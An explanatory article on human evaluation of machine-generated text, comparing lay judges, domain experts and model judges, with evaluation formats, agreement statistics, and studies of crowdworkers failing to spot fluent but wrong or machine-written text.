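# Lay Judges and Domain Experts in the Evaluation of Generated Text

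## What a judge of generated text is asked to do

In human evaluation of generated text, people read what a computer program has written and record how good it is. The programs include translation systems, summarizers, chatbots and large language models. Researchers in natural language generation, the field that studies such programs, have long used human verdicts as the standard for checking cheaper measures. Language models now do much of this judging too. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined 3,334 papers from four conferences and found that 46% of those from 2025 used a language model as a judge, while 43% used people.

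The value of a verdict depends on what the judge knows. Early systems often failed to produce coherent English, which any fluent reader can notice. But noticing a wrong drug interaction or a gap in a proof requires knowledge of medicine or mathematics. Anyone choosing judges or deciding whether to believe a published evaluation therefore needs to know which question the judges answered.

### The questions

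Seven questions cover most of what researchers want to know about a text. The table lists them roughly in order of how much knowledge a judge needs to answer them.

| Question | What the judge decides | What the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| Is it fluent? | Whether the sentences are grammatical and natural | The language |
| Is it coherent? | Whether the sentences fit together and stay on one subject | The language, and attention to the whole text |
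| Is it relevant? | Whether the content answers the request or covers the main points of a source | The request or the source |
| Is it correct? | Whether the claims are true | Knowledge of the subject, or a way to check |
| Is it useful? | Whether the intended reader can act on it | The subject and the reader's situation |
| Is it new? | Whether anyone has already said it | The published work on the question |
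| Is it important? | Whether it would change what people in the field think or do | The field and its open problems |

The first four are the common criteria in the research literature, according to *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024). The last three matter most when a system's output is presented as research.

An evaluation can ask judges only about how a text reads. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) instructed raters to measure quality by how human-like, fluent and coherent a text seemed, to treat simple English as equal to complex English, and to ignore an unfinished last sentence. A rater following these instructions could give full marks to a text in which every claim was false.

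The order is only approximate. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022), a survey of evaluation practice, describes a study of German summaries in which crowdsourced raters struggled to assess usefulness, as expected from the table. They also struggled to assess whether a summary repeated itself, which takes no knowledge of the subject.

The name of a criterion is a poor guide to what judges did. *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) compares three papers that all report "fluency". One gave almost no definition, another used the word for grammatical sentences, and the third for sentences that were both grammatical and logical. "Coherence" is an even poorer guide, since its published definitions include having a thematic structure, answering the user's request and simply having a meaning. An earlier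 survey of 165 papers, summarized by Gehrmann and colleagues, found that "fluency" had been used for 15 different criteria and that the exact wording of 65% of the evaluation questions was not reported. To understand what an evaluation measured, a reader needs to know what question the judges saw and what would have made one text score higher than another.

### A visible fault and a hidden fault

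Belz, Mille and Howcroft (2020), in *Disentangling the Properties of Human Evaluation Methods*, sort criteria by what the judge has to consult. For some, such as grammar, the text is enough. Others require the input that the system worked from, and others again, such as factual accuracy, require a source of knowledge about the world. Errors divide in a similar way. A visible fault is an error that a careful reader can find from the text alone. A hidden fault is one that nobody can find without knowledge or checks from outside the text. This piece of medical advice, invented for the purpose, contains one of each:

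> For a sprained ankle, adults can take one 400 mg ibuprofen tablet three times a day, with food. Rest the ankle for the first two days and keep it raised when you sit. Do not take more than two tablets in 24 hours. If you also take warfarin to prevent blood clots, ibuprofen is still a good choice, because the two medicines do not affect each other.

The visible fault is that the first sentence allows three tablets a day and the third allows two, so at least one is wrong. A reader can notice this contradiction without knowing anything about ibuprofen, but needs a pharmacist or the packet to tell which number to trust.

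The hidden fault is the advice about warfarin, which is much more dangerous than the other fault. Ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding in people who take warfarin, and doctors generally advise those patients against it. A pharmacist would notice the error immediately, but most other readers would have no reason to question the sentence, because it is grammatical, stays on topic and includes an explanation.

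Finding a hidden fault does not always take an expert. Anyone who looked up the two drugs together would soon find the warning, but first they would have to suspect that something was wrong. Summaries are easier to check because the researcher can give the judge the original document. Gehrmann and colleagues give the example of a summary in which a "former London mayoral candidate" has become a "former London mayor". The summary reads well on its own, but a lay reader who also has the article can catch the mistake.

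### The judges

A lay judge is fluent in the language of the text but has no training in its subject. Many lay judges are crowdworkers, whom researchers hire through an online task market such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and pay per item. A domain expert has trained and works in the field the text is about. A specialist on the question is a domain expert who has worked on the exact question the text claims to answer. A model judge is a language model that rates or compares texts.

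Whether a judge is an expert depends on the text. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2024), a standard form for recording how an evaluation was run, gives meteorologists assessing a weather-forecast generator and nurses assessing a generator of intensive-care reports as examples of domain experts. If the two groups changed places, both would be lay judges. A report that "experts" approved a text therefore means little unless it states their field.

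The step from domain expert to specialist matters most for the last two questions in the table. A number theorist can confirm line by line that a proof about prime numbers is correct without knowing that someone published the same result six years ago.

Van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019), in *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, recommend a large group of ordinary readers over a handful of experts. They argue that experts bring their own opinions and biases to a text, and that expert judgments predict the reactions of general readers only to a limited extent. This is a good reason to ask patients whether they can follow a leaflet, but not whether the doses in it are right. The recommendation also reflects what researchers were measuring at the time. Of the 89 conference papers from 2018 in the survey, 13 used fluency as a criterion and three used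 correctness. Van der Lee and colleagues still accept that experts can find problems that general readers miss.

### Three ways to record a verdict

The most common format is the scale rating. The judge reads one text and gives it a number, often from 1 to 5, to answer a question ("How fluent is this text?") or to show agreement with a statement ("This text is fluent"). Ratings are quick to collect and easy to average. But one judge's 4 may be another's 3, and a 3 for correctness does not show which sentence was wrong. A scale with few points also makes it hard to distinguish two good texts. Van der Lee and colleagues recommend seven points and several questions for each criterion.

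Scores for different criteria also tend to be correlated. Belz, Mille and Howcroft point to studies in which scores for readability and for faithfulness of meaning rose and fell almost together, although a text can easily have one without the other. Asking about each criterion separately costs more, and it reduces the correlation in some experiments, but in others the scores stayed close. A lay judge's high score for correctness may therefore partly reflect the text's style.

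In a pairwise choice, the judge sees two texts and picks the better one. The judges in the human evaluation for *MAUVE* (2021), an automatic measure of the gap between machine and human text, had five options, from "definitely A" to "definitely B", with a tie in the middle that they were to use sparingly. The format suits a quality like fluency, for which no one can define a perfect score but most readers can say which of two texts has more. It doesn't show whether either text is good. Given two versions of the ibuprofen advice, one with the dose corrected and both with the warfarin sentence intact, a lay judge will sensibly prefer the corrected one, even though it could still put a patient in hospital. The number of pairs also grows quickly as systems are added, and ten systems make 45 pairs, though ranking algorithms can reduce the number of comparisons that judges have to make.

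In the third format, error marking, the judge marks each error in the text and assigns it a type and sometimes a severity. Researchers in machine translation adopted a scheme of this kind, Multidimensional Quality Metrics, after scores from 0 to 100 no longer reliably separated the best systems. Gehrmann and colleagues report that those scores often placed human translations below machine ones, while error marking ranked the human translations higher. The new scheme also relies on expert annotators, so the change of format may not be the only reason for the different ranking.

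Error marking is slow. In a 2021 exercise on factual accuracy, agreement between annotators was high, but a 300-word text took an annotator 20 to 30 minutes and cost about US$30. The method also handles omissions poorly. If advice should mention warfarin but doesn't, the annotator has no sentence to mark. Nor does error marking measure usefulness, since a text with no errors may still be useless.

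Usefulness is often easier to test by giving readers the text and recording whether they finish a task or how long they take. Researchers call this extrinsic evaluation, while intrinsic evaluation looks only at the text. Extrinsic evaluation costs more, and only three of the 89 papers in the 2018 survey attempted it.

### Measuring agreement

Two judges rarely give identical verdicts, so researchers report how much the judges agree. When judges rank texts, the usual measure of agreement is a rank correlation. It is 1 when two judges rank the texts identically, −1 when one ranking reverses the other, and near 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

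Kendall's tau, one version of rank correlation, is calculated by counting pairs. Suppose one judge ranks five texts A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Of the ten possible pairs, the judges put eight in the same order and two (A with B, and D with E) in opposite orders, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Spearman's rho, the other common version, uses the differences between the ranks and is 0.8 for the same data, so a report should name the version it uses.

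Researchers usually compare model judges with people by correlating their scores. Yang and colleagues found median correlations of about 0.4 or lower for fluency and coherence, with wide variation between studies. However, a rank correlation measures only whether two judges put texts in the same order, not whether their scores are equally high. If one judge scores every text two points below another, their rank correlation is 1, even if the first would reject everything the second accepts.

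For verdicts in categories, such as pass and fail, the simplest measure is the percentage of texts on which the judges agree. Some of that agreement would arise by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of texts on which the two judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept the same pass rate but gave verdicts without regard to the text. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

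Suppose two judges each pass 70 of the same 100 texts and agree on 80 of them. By chance they would both pass 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the texts and both fail 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

Whether an agreement score of 0.52 is good depends on the scale. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of agreement in reading images of broken shoulders, uses a popular set of labels under which 0.52 is "moderate", but acknowledges that the labels are arbitrary. On the scale in *Medical Diagnostic Tests*, a statistical review, the same score is weak. In the 2018 papers that reported agreement on generated text, most scores fell between 0.3 and 0.5.

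Kappa also depends on how many texts the judges pass. If the same two judges had each passed 90 texts and still agreed on 80, p_e would be 0.82 and kappa would fall to −0.11, slightly worse than chance. As systems improve and judges begin to pass almost everything, kappa can fall sharply even if the judges agree as often as before. It is therefore best to report the percentage of agreement alongside kappa, as van der Lee and colleagues recommend.

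Kappa and rank correlation compare judges with each other, not with the truth about the texts. Suppose that two lay judges read 100 pieces of medical advice. Thirty contain visible faults, another 20 contain only a hidden fault like the one about warfarin, and 50 are sound. Both judges fail the 30 and pass the other 70. They agree on every text, so kappa is 1, but each has approved 20 pieces of dangerous advice. A pharmacist who correctly fails the 50 faulty texts and passes the rest agrees with each lay judge on only 80 texts, for a kappa of 0.6.

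A researcher who screened out judges for disagreeing with the majority would drop the pharmacist. Gehrmann and colleagues warn against discarding such ratings without knowing why the judges disagree, since disagreement can reflect a real difference in point of view as well as a mistake. Domain experts also disagree among themselves, sometimes with good reason on both sides.

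## Why coherent English was the first test

For decades, evaluators of text-generating programs first had to find out whether the output made sense, because checking the facts in a paragraph was pointless if its sentences were unrelated.

### Shannon's approximations to English

Statistical models of language go back to the study of telegraphy. The mathematician Claude Shannon wanted to know how much capacity a telegraph or telephone line needs, which depends on how predictable the messages are. His *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) includes six samples of random text, produced under increasingly demanding rules, to show how close statistics alone can come to English.

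| Rule for choosing the next letter or word | How the sample begins |
|---|---|
| All letters and the space are equally likely | XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ |
| Letters appear as often as they do in English | OCRO HLI RGWR NMIELWIS |
| Each letter depends on the one before | ON IE ANTSOUTINYS ARE T INCTORE |
| Each letter depends on the two before | IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT FROURE |
| Words appear as often as they do in English | REPRESENTING AND SPEEDILY IS AN GOOD APT |
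| Each word depends on the one before | THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER |

To make each letter depend on the one before it, Shannon opened a book at random and copied down a letter. He then turned to another page, read until he met the same letter, and copied the letter that followed it. Repeating this produces text in which pairs of letters appear about as often as they do in English, and the same method works for words.

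Shannon noticed that the samples hold together over about twice the range the rule covers. The last rule links only neighboring words, but its sample contains "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which could easily come from a real sentence. The sample as a whole is about nothing, but that didn't matter to Shannon. He called meaning "irrelevant to the engineering problem" because a telegraph line has to carry false messages as accurately as true ones.

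A modern language model also produces text by choosing a probable next word. It learns the probabilities from an enormous collection of text and bases each choice on thousands of earlier words, whereas Shannon's last rule used only one. Even so, a probable word can make the sentence false.

### Perplexity

Researchers needed a number for how well a model had learned the statistics of a language. The standard choice is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text that somebody has already written. If the model gave the N words of the text the probabilities p_1, p_2, …, p_N, each based on the words before it, then

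perplexity = (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives the four words in "The dog barked loudly" probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4, their product is 1/256. The perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that predicted every word with certainty would score 1.

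Shannon measured information by entropy, the average amount of information per letter. He estimated it for English in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). Perplexity expresses the same idea on a different scale. A perplexity of 4 per word corresponds to two bits of information per word, because 2 × 2 = 4. Most models divide text into pieces shorter than words, so perplexities are comparable only if researchers use the same text and count its units in the same way.

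A low perplexity doesn't show that a model gets its facts right. Suppose a 100-word leaflet correctly warns that ibuprofen "increases" the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin, and two models differ only on that word. The first gives "increases" a probability of 0.4, while the second gives it 0.1 and gives "reduces" 0.4. If the first model has a perplexity of 20 on the leaflet, the second has a perplexity of about 20.3. Almost nobody would notice the difference in a table of results, yet the second model is four times as likely to write the dangerous version as the safe one. If the leaflet had contained the mistake, the second model could have had the lower perplexity.

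Perplexity also measures how well a model predicts human writing, which is only indirect evidence of how well it writes, so people still had to read the output.

### GPT-2 and the case for ordinary readers

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2, opens with the claim that the model "generates coherent paragraphs of text". GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers learned in training, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the web. On WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, it lowered the best known perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 39.1 to 18.3.

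GPT-2's writing was unreliable, and OpenAI reported that getting a good sample usually took a few tries. About half the samples were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, but the model could do much worse on highly technical ones. It repeated itself, changed the subject without warning and sometimes described fires burning under water.

Coherence was a sensible thing to test at the time because models often failed at it and any fluent reader could see when they had. Researchers could therefore hire crowdworkers instead of finding a specialist for each topic. In one experiment described below, this cost as little as 25 cents a text, a small fraction of the cost of marking factual errors. Readers' judgments also distinguished weak systems from strong ones, which is the main thing a developer comparing two models wants from a test.

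The separation was already shrinking within the GPT-2 family. Researchers at Cornell University, working with OpenAI, asked people how credible they found news stories that GPT-2 had continued from an opening sentence or two. *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020) describes the first stage in its appendix. Groups of 125 crowdworkers read either a real *New York Times* story about North Korea or a GPT-2 version of it. In late 2019 OpenAI published credibility scores of 6.07 out of 10 for a model with 355 million parameters, 6.72 for one with 774 million and 6.91 for the full model. The last step doubled the model's size but added only 0.19 points. In an earlier post, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *Times* articles.

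### GPT-3 and the news articles

A year later OpenAI had GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's researchers tested whether readers could tell the model's news articles from real ones. They took 25 headlines and subtitles from a news website and had models of eight sizes write articles of about 200 words for them. About 80 people in the United States took a quiz for each model. Under each headline they saw either the real article or the generated one, and rated it on a five-point scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle.

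Random guessing would be right half the time. Readers identified 86% of articles correctly when the machine-written ones came from a deliberately bad model, included to check that they were paying attention. Accuracy was 76% for the smallest version of GPT-3, 55% for the second largest and 52% for the largest. It was also 52% in a follow-up with articles of about 500 words, so more text did not help. Readers were still trying, since they spent longer on the articles from the larger models.

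Readers did worst on a generated article about a split in the United Methodist Church, with only 12% of answers correct. The article includes a plausible but false account of how a tenth of the church's members left in 1968 to form the Evangelical United Brethren Church. The Evangelical United Brethren actually merged with the Methodists that year to create the United Methodist Church.

The article also contradicts itself. It first describes the breakaway denomination as conservative, but a few sentences later the people planning to leave are those who opposed stricter rules on gay clergy and same-sex weddings. The researchers asked only who wrote the article and told nobody to check whether it was consistent or true.

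### How the test ran out

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) examined whether ordinary readers could still do this job with stories, local news articles and recipes. They collected 50 human-written passages of each kind, then generated 50 more of each with GPT-2 and another 50 of each with GPT-3. Each passage ended at the first sentence break after 100 words.

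The judges were 780 crowdworkers in the United States, all with good records on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each received $1.25 to read five passages of the same kind, some written by people and some by one of the two models. They rated each passage on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated" and explained their answers. Clark and colleagues threw out the work of people whose explanations were copied, vague or inconsistent with their ratings.

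Judges identified the source correctly 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 but only 49.9% of the time with GPT-3, no better than guessing. The drop was largest for stories, from 62% to 48%. Judges called about two thirds of the passages in the GPT-3 experiments human, although half were generated, and they chose one of the "definitely" answers about as often as the judges who read GPT-2 passages. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was close to zero.

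In a sample of 150 explanations from judges, Clark and colleagues found almost twice as many remarks about form, such as spelling, grammar and style, as about what the text meant. Judges disagreed about whether a spelling mistake was a sign of a human author or a machine. Many were looking for the faults of older systems, assuming that a computer could not write good English or describe a pirate who wanted to be at home with his family.

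Clark and colleagues then tried to train 1,170 new judges without making the task much longer. One group read advice to look for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar or style. Another practiced on three passages, with the right answer and an explanation after each, and a third compared pairs of human and generated passages. Accuracy rose to 52% with the advice, 55% with the practice passages and 53% with the pairs. Only the practice passages made a statistically significant difference, and that difference disappeared when Clark and colleagues looked at stories, news and recipes separately.

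The practice doubled the share of judges' remarks that concerned meaning, from 25% to 50%, yet the judges still got almost half of the answers wrong. This may be because 100 words of a story or recipe contain few claims that a reader can check, so even a judge who concentrates on meaning has little evidence to use. Longer training might also have worked better. Clark and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which trained judges identified a GPT-2 model's output 71% of the time, though the conditions were too different for a direct comparison.

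An accuracy of 50% means that these judges could not tell GPT-3's writing from people's in short passages, not that GPT-3 wrote as well as people. The test had reached saturation, meaning that it no longer separated the best systems from each other or from people. Harder tests later reached saturation too. Clark and colleagues suspected that researchers had been assuming that anyone fluent in a language can judge generated text in it. They recommended evaluations that give people a reason to consider content and usefulness, especially because crowdworkers paid by the item have an incentive to read quickly.

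### Who can still recognize generated text

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are now obsolete, and later experiments have produced mixed results. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked people to rate news fragments from 0 (certainly machine) to 100 (certainly human). They found no significant difference between the ratings of human text and of text from six models, including GPT-4o. This is weak evidence because about 98% of the fragments were generated, leaving very few human ones for comparison. The published totals are also hard to reconcile. Loth and colleagues describe 1,054 participants who each judged at least five fragments, which would give more than 5,000 judgments, but they report only 2,318.

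People who regularly write with chatbots can identify generated text far better. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paired published magazine and newspaper articles with generated articles on the same topics. Four readers who rarely used chatbots, or never used them for writing, identified 57% of the generated articles but also mislabeled about half of the human ones as generated. Their confidence still averaged 4 on a five-point scale. Five frequent users who read the same batch identified 93% of the generated articles and mislabeled about 4% of the human ones.

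Russell and colleagues then gave the frequent users four more batches, including some articles that a model had paraphrased or rewritten to sound human. The majority vote of the five was wrong on only one of the 300 articles. But one of them, who relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author, caught only 17% of the articles from a newer model, o1-pro, and none of the o1-pro articles written to sound human. The sample was also small, and Russell and colleagues had recruited four of the five because their backgrounds resembled that of the first, who had done almost perfectly.

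These readers had learned to recognize common features of language models' writing, such as words like "vibrant" and "crucial", formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. Russell and colleagues chose articles that took no specialized knowledge to understand. Such a reader might recognize that a chatbot had written a leaflet on ibuprofen and still believe what it said about warfarin. Recognizing a machine's style does not replace knowledge of the subject, and a generated text may be entirely correct.

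Skill at spotting generated text may not carry over to conversation. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people exchange messages for five minutes with a person and a chatbot at the same time and then decide which was the person. This is the three-player version of Alan Turing's 1950 test. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to act as an introverted young person who used slang, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time, compared with 36% without that persona. Participants were not just guessing, since they picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

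How often the participants used chatbots had no consistent effect on their accuracy. This result may differ from the article experiment's because brief, slangy messages leave little room for the stock phrases that frequent users recognize. Jones and Bergen also found that many participants relied on small talk, while fewer said something bizarre to see the reaction, which worked much better.

The time limit may matter too. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) ran the three-player game without one, and only one participant mistook the language model for the person. They concluded that claims of passing the test were premature. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so comparing them doesn't show how much the extra time helped.

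### Where coherence is still the right test

Coherence is still worth testing wherever models fail at it. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) asked how small a model can be and still write coherent English. The smallest version of GPT-2, with about 125 million parameters, could rarely keep a text consistent for more than a few words. Eldan and Li suspected that web text was too varied for such small models to learn, so they trained even smaller ones on simpler text.

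"TinyStories" used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write a large collection of short stories in words that a three- or four-year-old would know. Each request included three random words from a list of about 1,500, because the models would otherwise have written nearly the same story repeatedly. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters, trained only on these stories, could write several paragraphs that made sense.

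To compare models, Eldan and Li wrote roughly 50 story openings, had each model continue every opening ten times, and asked GPT-4 to score the results out of 10. "Consistency" means how well the continuation fits the opening. Width is the number of values a model uses to represent each piece of text. The TinyStories models in this table all have 12 layers.

| Model | Grammar | Consistency | Creativity |
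|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, width 64 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| TinyStories, width 256 | 7.8 | 8.4 | 6.7 |
| TinyStories, width 768 | 8.3 | 9.2 | 7.0 |
| GPT-2, 774 million parameters | 6.4 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4 | 8.8 | 9.9 | 8.2 |

Grammar scores leveled off earlier in training than the others, and smaller models could master grammar. In one opening, a girl called Lucy is stuck on a wall after her ladder falls, and a park ranger shouts to her. A model with 1 million parameters had the ranger ask what she was doing there and Lucy reply, "I'm going to help!" Her reply is fluent but makes no sense in the story, and GPT-4 gave the continuation 6 for grammar and 2 for consistency.

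The marks should be read with caution because GPT-4 had helped write the training stories and was also marking its own work, and GPT-2 had not been trained specifically on stories for small children. But any fluent adult could check the verdict on Lucy, and the marks clearly separate models at the bottom of the range. A developer training a very small model can learn a lot from such a test before paying anyone to check facts.

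The same is likely to be true of languages with little training text. Eldan and Li hoped their method would help there, although they tested it only in English. A model that writes flawless English may still write ungrammatically or incoherently in a language that was rare in its training data, so its English results are a poor guide. Fluent speakers are the right first judges of such text. A model judge would be risky because it may have been trained on the same small supply of text.

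## How lay judges go wrong as the text improves

Careless and careful judges usually agree when a model writes nonsense, but their verdicts diverge once the text is good enough to pass at a glance. Lay judges then make mistakes partly because they lack specialized knowledge, but also because some read too fast, some have no consistent standard, and many give credit for a confident manner. An evaluator who knows the cause of the mistakes can sometimes fix it without hiring an expert.

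### Hurried reading and shifting standards

*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) tested the usual way of evaluating stories written by models. It began with a survey of 45 papers from 2018 to 2020 that used Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to judge open-ended text such as stories and puns. Most of the papers used a five-point scale, and three workers per text was the most common number. Of the 45 papers, 32 did not report what qualifications the workers needed, and 35 did not report their pay.

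For their own experiment, Karpinska and colleagues took 200 prompts from a Reddit forum where users write stories based on short ideas. They paired each prompt with one story by a forum user and one by GPT-2, which they had trained further on stories from the forum, and cut every story to at most 150 words. Three workers rated each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability, without knowing that a machine had written some of them.

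Separate groups of workers rated the human stories on three different days, and another group rated GPT-2's stories. A further group saw both stories for each prompt side by side. Three English teachers also rated all 400 stories, one at a time.

| Judges and display | Stories | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, one story at a time | Human (range over three days) | 3.86–4.00 | 3.92–4.11 | 3.46–3.71 | 3.37–3.73 |
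| Crowdworkers, one story at a time | GPT-2 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Crowdworkers, side by side | Human | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| Crowdworkers, side by side | GPT-2 | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
| Teachers, one story at a time | Human | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
| Teachers, one story at a time | GPT-2 | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

Workers who saw one story at a time barely distinguished GPT-2's writing from people's. Judged against the ratings of human stories collected on the third day, GPT-2 seemed to keep to the prompt as well as people did, scoring 3.44 for relevance against their 3.46. The teachers gave GPT-2 only 2.54. Anyone can see whether a story has anything to do with dentists, so a lack of expertise does not explain why the workers missed such faults.

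Many Mechanical Turk workers had hardly read the stories. The working times the platform records are too long, because workers open several tasks at once and leave them waiting, so Karpinska and colleagues instead measured the time between submissions. One worker with a recorded average of 360 seconds per story had actually spent an average of 22 seconds and a median of 13, about a quarter of the time the fastest teacher took. Removing everyone with a median under 40 seconds eliminated 42% of the ratings on average, and as many as 72% in one experiment. On the second day, removing these workers raised the coherence score of the human-written stories from 3.92 to 4.33.

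Stricter entry requirements did little to solve this. Even among workers with at least 10,000 approved tasks and a 99% approval rate, the time limit removed 35% of the ratings. People who post tasks rarely reject work, so almost every worker has an excellent record.

The workers' standards were also inconsistent. Someone who reads one rambling GPT-2 story after another may start to score them generously. When workers saw the human story beside GPT-2's, the gap in relevance scores grew from at most 0.27 points to 0.79. Karpinska and colleagues had recruited these workers under the same conditions as the others, so showing the stories side by side probably widened the gap.

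The workers who rated stories side by side still agreed very little on individual stories. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects agreement for chance as kappa does, never exceeded 0.20 on any criterion. Averaging hundreds of ratings can separate two systems even when each rating is mostly noise, but it doesn't help someone decide whether one particular text is good enough to publish.

Practice may explain part of the teachers' advantage. They said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, whereas most of the workers rated only one or two. The teachers had also rated all the human stories a week before they saw any of GPT-2's, so they already knew what a competent story from the forum looked like. The experiment can't separate the effects of this practice from those of their training.

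The teachers slowed down for GPT-2's stories, from 70 seconds a story to 87, because they were trying to work out what the author had meant. The crowdworkers sped up, from 135 seconds on the first day of human stories to 92. Rating 200 stories cost $187.50 with the teachers, not much more than the roughly $144 it cost with crowdworkers. Three certified teachers from a freelance website, who cost $262.50, reached similar verdicts.

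### What better management can fix

Newer work suggests that crowdworkers can be fairly reliable when researchers manage them well and ask questions they can answer. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) studied systems that answer a search query by finding documents and summarizing them. They paid freelancers to write answers of about 250 words from retrieved passages and had GPT-4o write others from the same passages. 420 English-speaking crowdworkers then compared the answers in pairs, judging which was easier to follow, which covered more aspects of the topic, and which was better overall, among other things. Five workers judged each pair.

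Gienapp and colleagues rejected any questionnaire of 15 pairs that a worker had finished in under ten minutes. Agreement among the remaining workers was still low, with an average alpha of 0.19. They then used a statistical model to estimate each worker's competence and dropped roughly the lowest quarter, which raised alpha to 0.41. In a smaller trial, workers rated one answer at a time, and alpha reached only 0.21 after the same correction. Choosing between two answers therefore seems to produce more consistent judgments than rating one. Seeing two texts is not enough, since Karpinska and colleagues found that workers who saw two stories side by side but rated each on a scale agreed no better than those who saw one story at a time.

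The method itself accounts for part of the rise in agreement from 0.19 to 0.41. The statistical model estimates a worker's competence from how well their choices fit everyone else's, so removing the lowest-scoring workers will tend to raise agreement. The procedure could also remove the one worker who knew that a popular answer was wrong, like the pharmacist who disagreed with two lay judges in the earlier example.

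Gienapp and colleagues avoided this danger by leaving factual correctness out of the study, because judging it would have required comparing each answer with its sources in detail. Their list does include "topical correctness", but the question for that item was which response "better answers the query". GPT-4o's answers averaged 4.2 for overall quality on a scale from 1 to 6, and the freelancers' averaged 2.8. The result is good evidence that readers preferred GPT-4o's answers, but not that those answers were true.

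### Style taken for substance

Even a judge who takes the time to read may reward the wrong things. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, examined this by planting faults in answers to 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. They had GPT-4 write twelve versions of each answer and edited them where necessary. Some had factual errors, others had spelling or grammatical mistakes, and half were about 50 words long instead of 100.

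The judges were 377 crowdworkers, who saw two answers at a time and chose the better one or declared a tie. They had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice. Wu and Aji also recruited 20 "experts", whose qualification was a master's degree from an English-speaking country. These experts had no special knowledge of the questions, so they count here as well-educated lay judges.

To turn the choices into scores, Wu and Aji used the Elo system from chess. If two versions have ratings R_A and R_B, the first has an expected score against the second of

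E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a tie as a half. Two versions with equal ratings have an expected score of 0.5 each. Every version started at 1000 and gained or lost points after each comparison. These are the ratings for all the 100-word versions and for the short correct one:

| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers | Graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 |
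| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct but short | 970 | 1029 |

The crowdworkers rated answers with several major factual errors above short answers with no errors, and slightly above correct answers in clumsy English. Against the full correct answer, the version with major errors had an expected score of 0.41, not far from the 0.5 that would mean the two were rated equally. One such answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress, along with "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga, which a reader could doubt without any training in psychology.

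The graduates did better, putting the answers with major errors last among these seven, with an expected score of 0.17 against the correct version. Their ratings are less precise, because they judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. They also preferred a long answer with one minor error to a short correct one. This is not necessarily a mistake, since a fuller answer may be more useful even with a wrong name in it.

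Asking crowdworkers about accuracy separately made almost no difference when Wu and Aji tried it. They asked separate questions on accuracy, helpfulness and language, so that a judge who liked the length or tone of an answer could record that outside the accuracy rating. For accuracy, the crowdworkers gave short answers with several major errors a rating of 955 and short correct answers 963.

A preference for style can also distort comparisons of real systems. In early 2023, several groups trained openly available language models on ChatGPT's answers, hoping to copy its abilities cheaply. One group claimed that its model, Vicuna, had reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. To check such claims, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues built their own imitation models (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, 2023). About 70 crowdworkers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts,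 without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

Gudibande and colleagues then gave the models tests with known answers on academic subjects, general facts and programming. The imitation models did no better than the models they were built from, and sometimes did worse. Adding more of ChatGPT's answers to the training data did not help.

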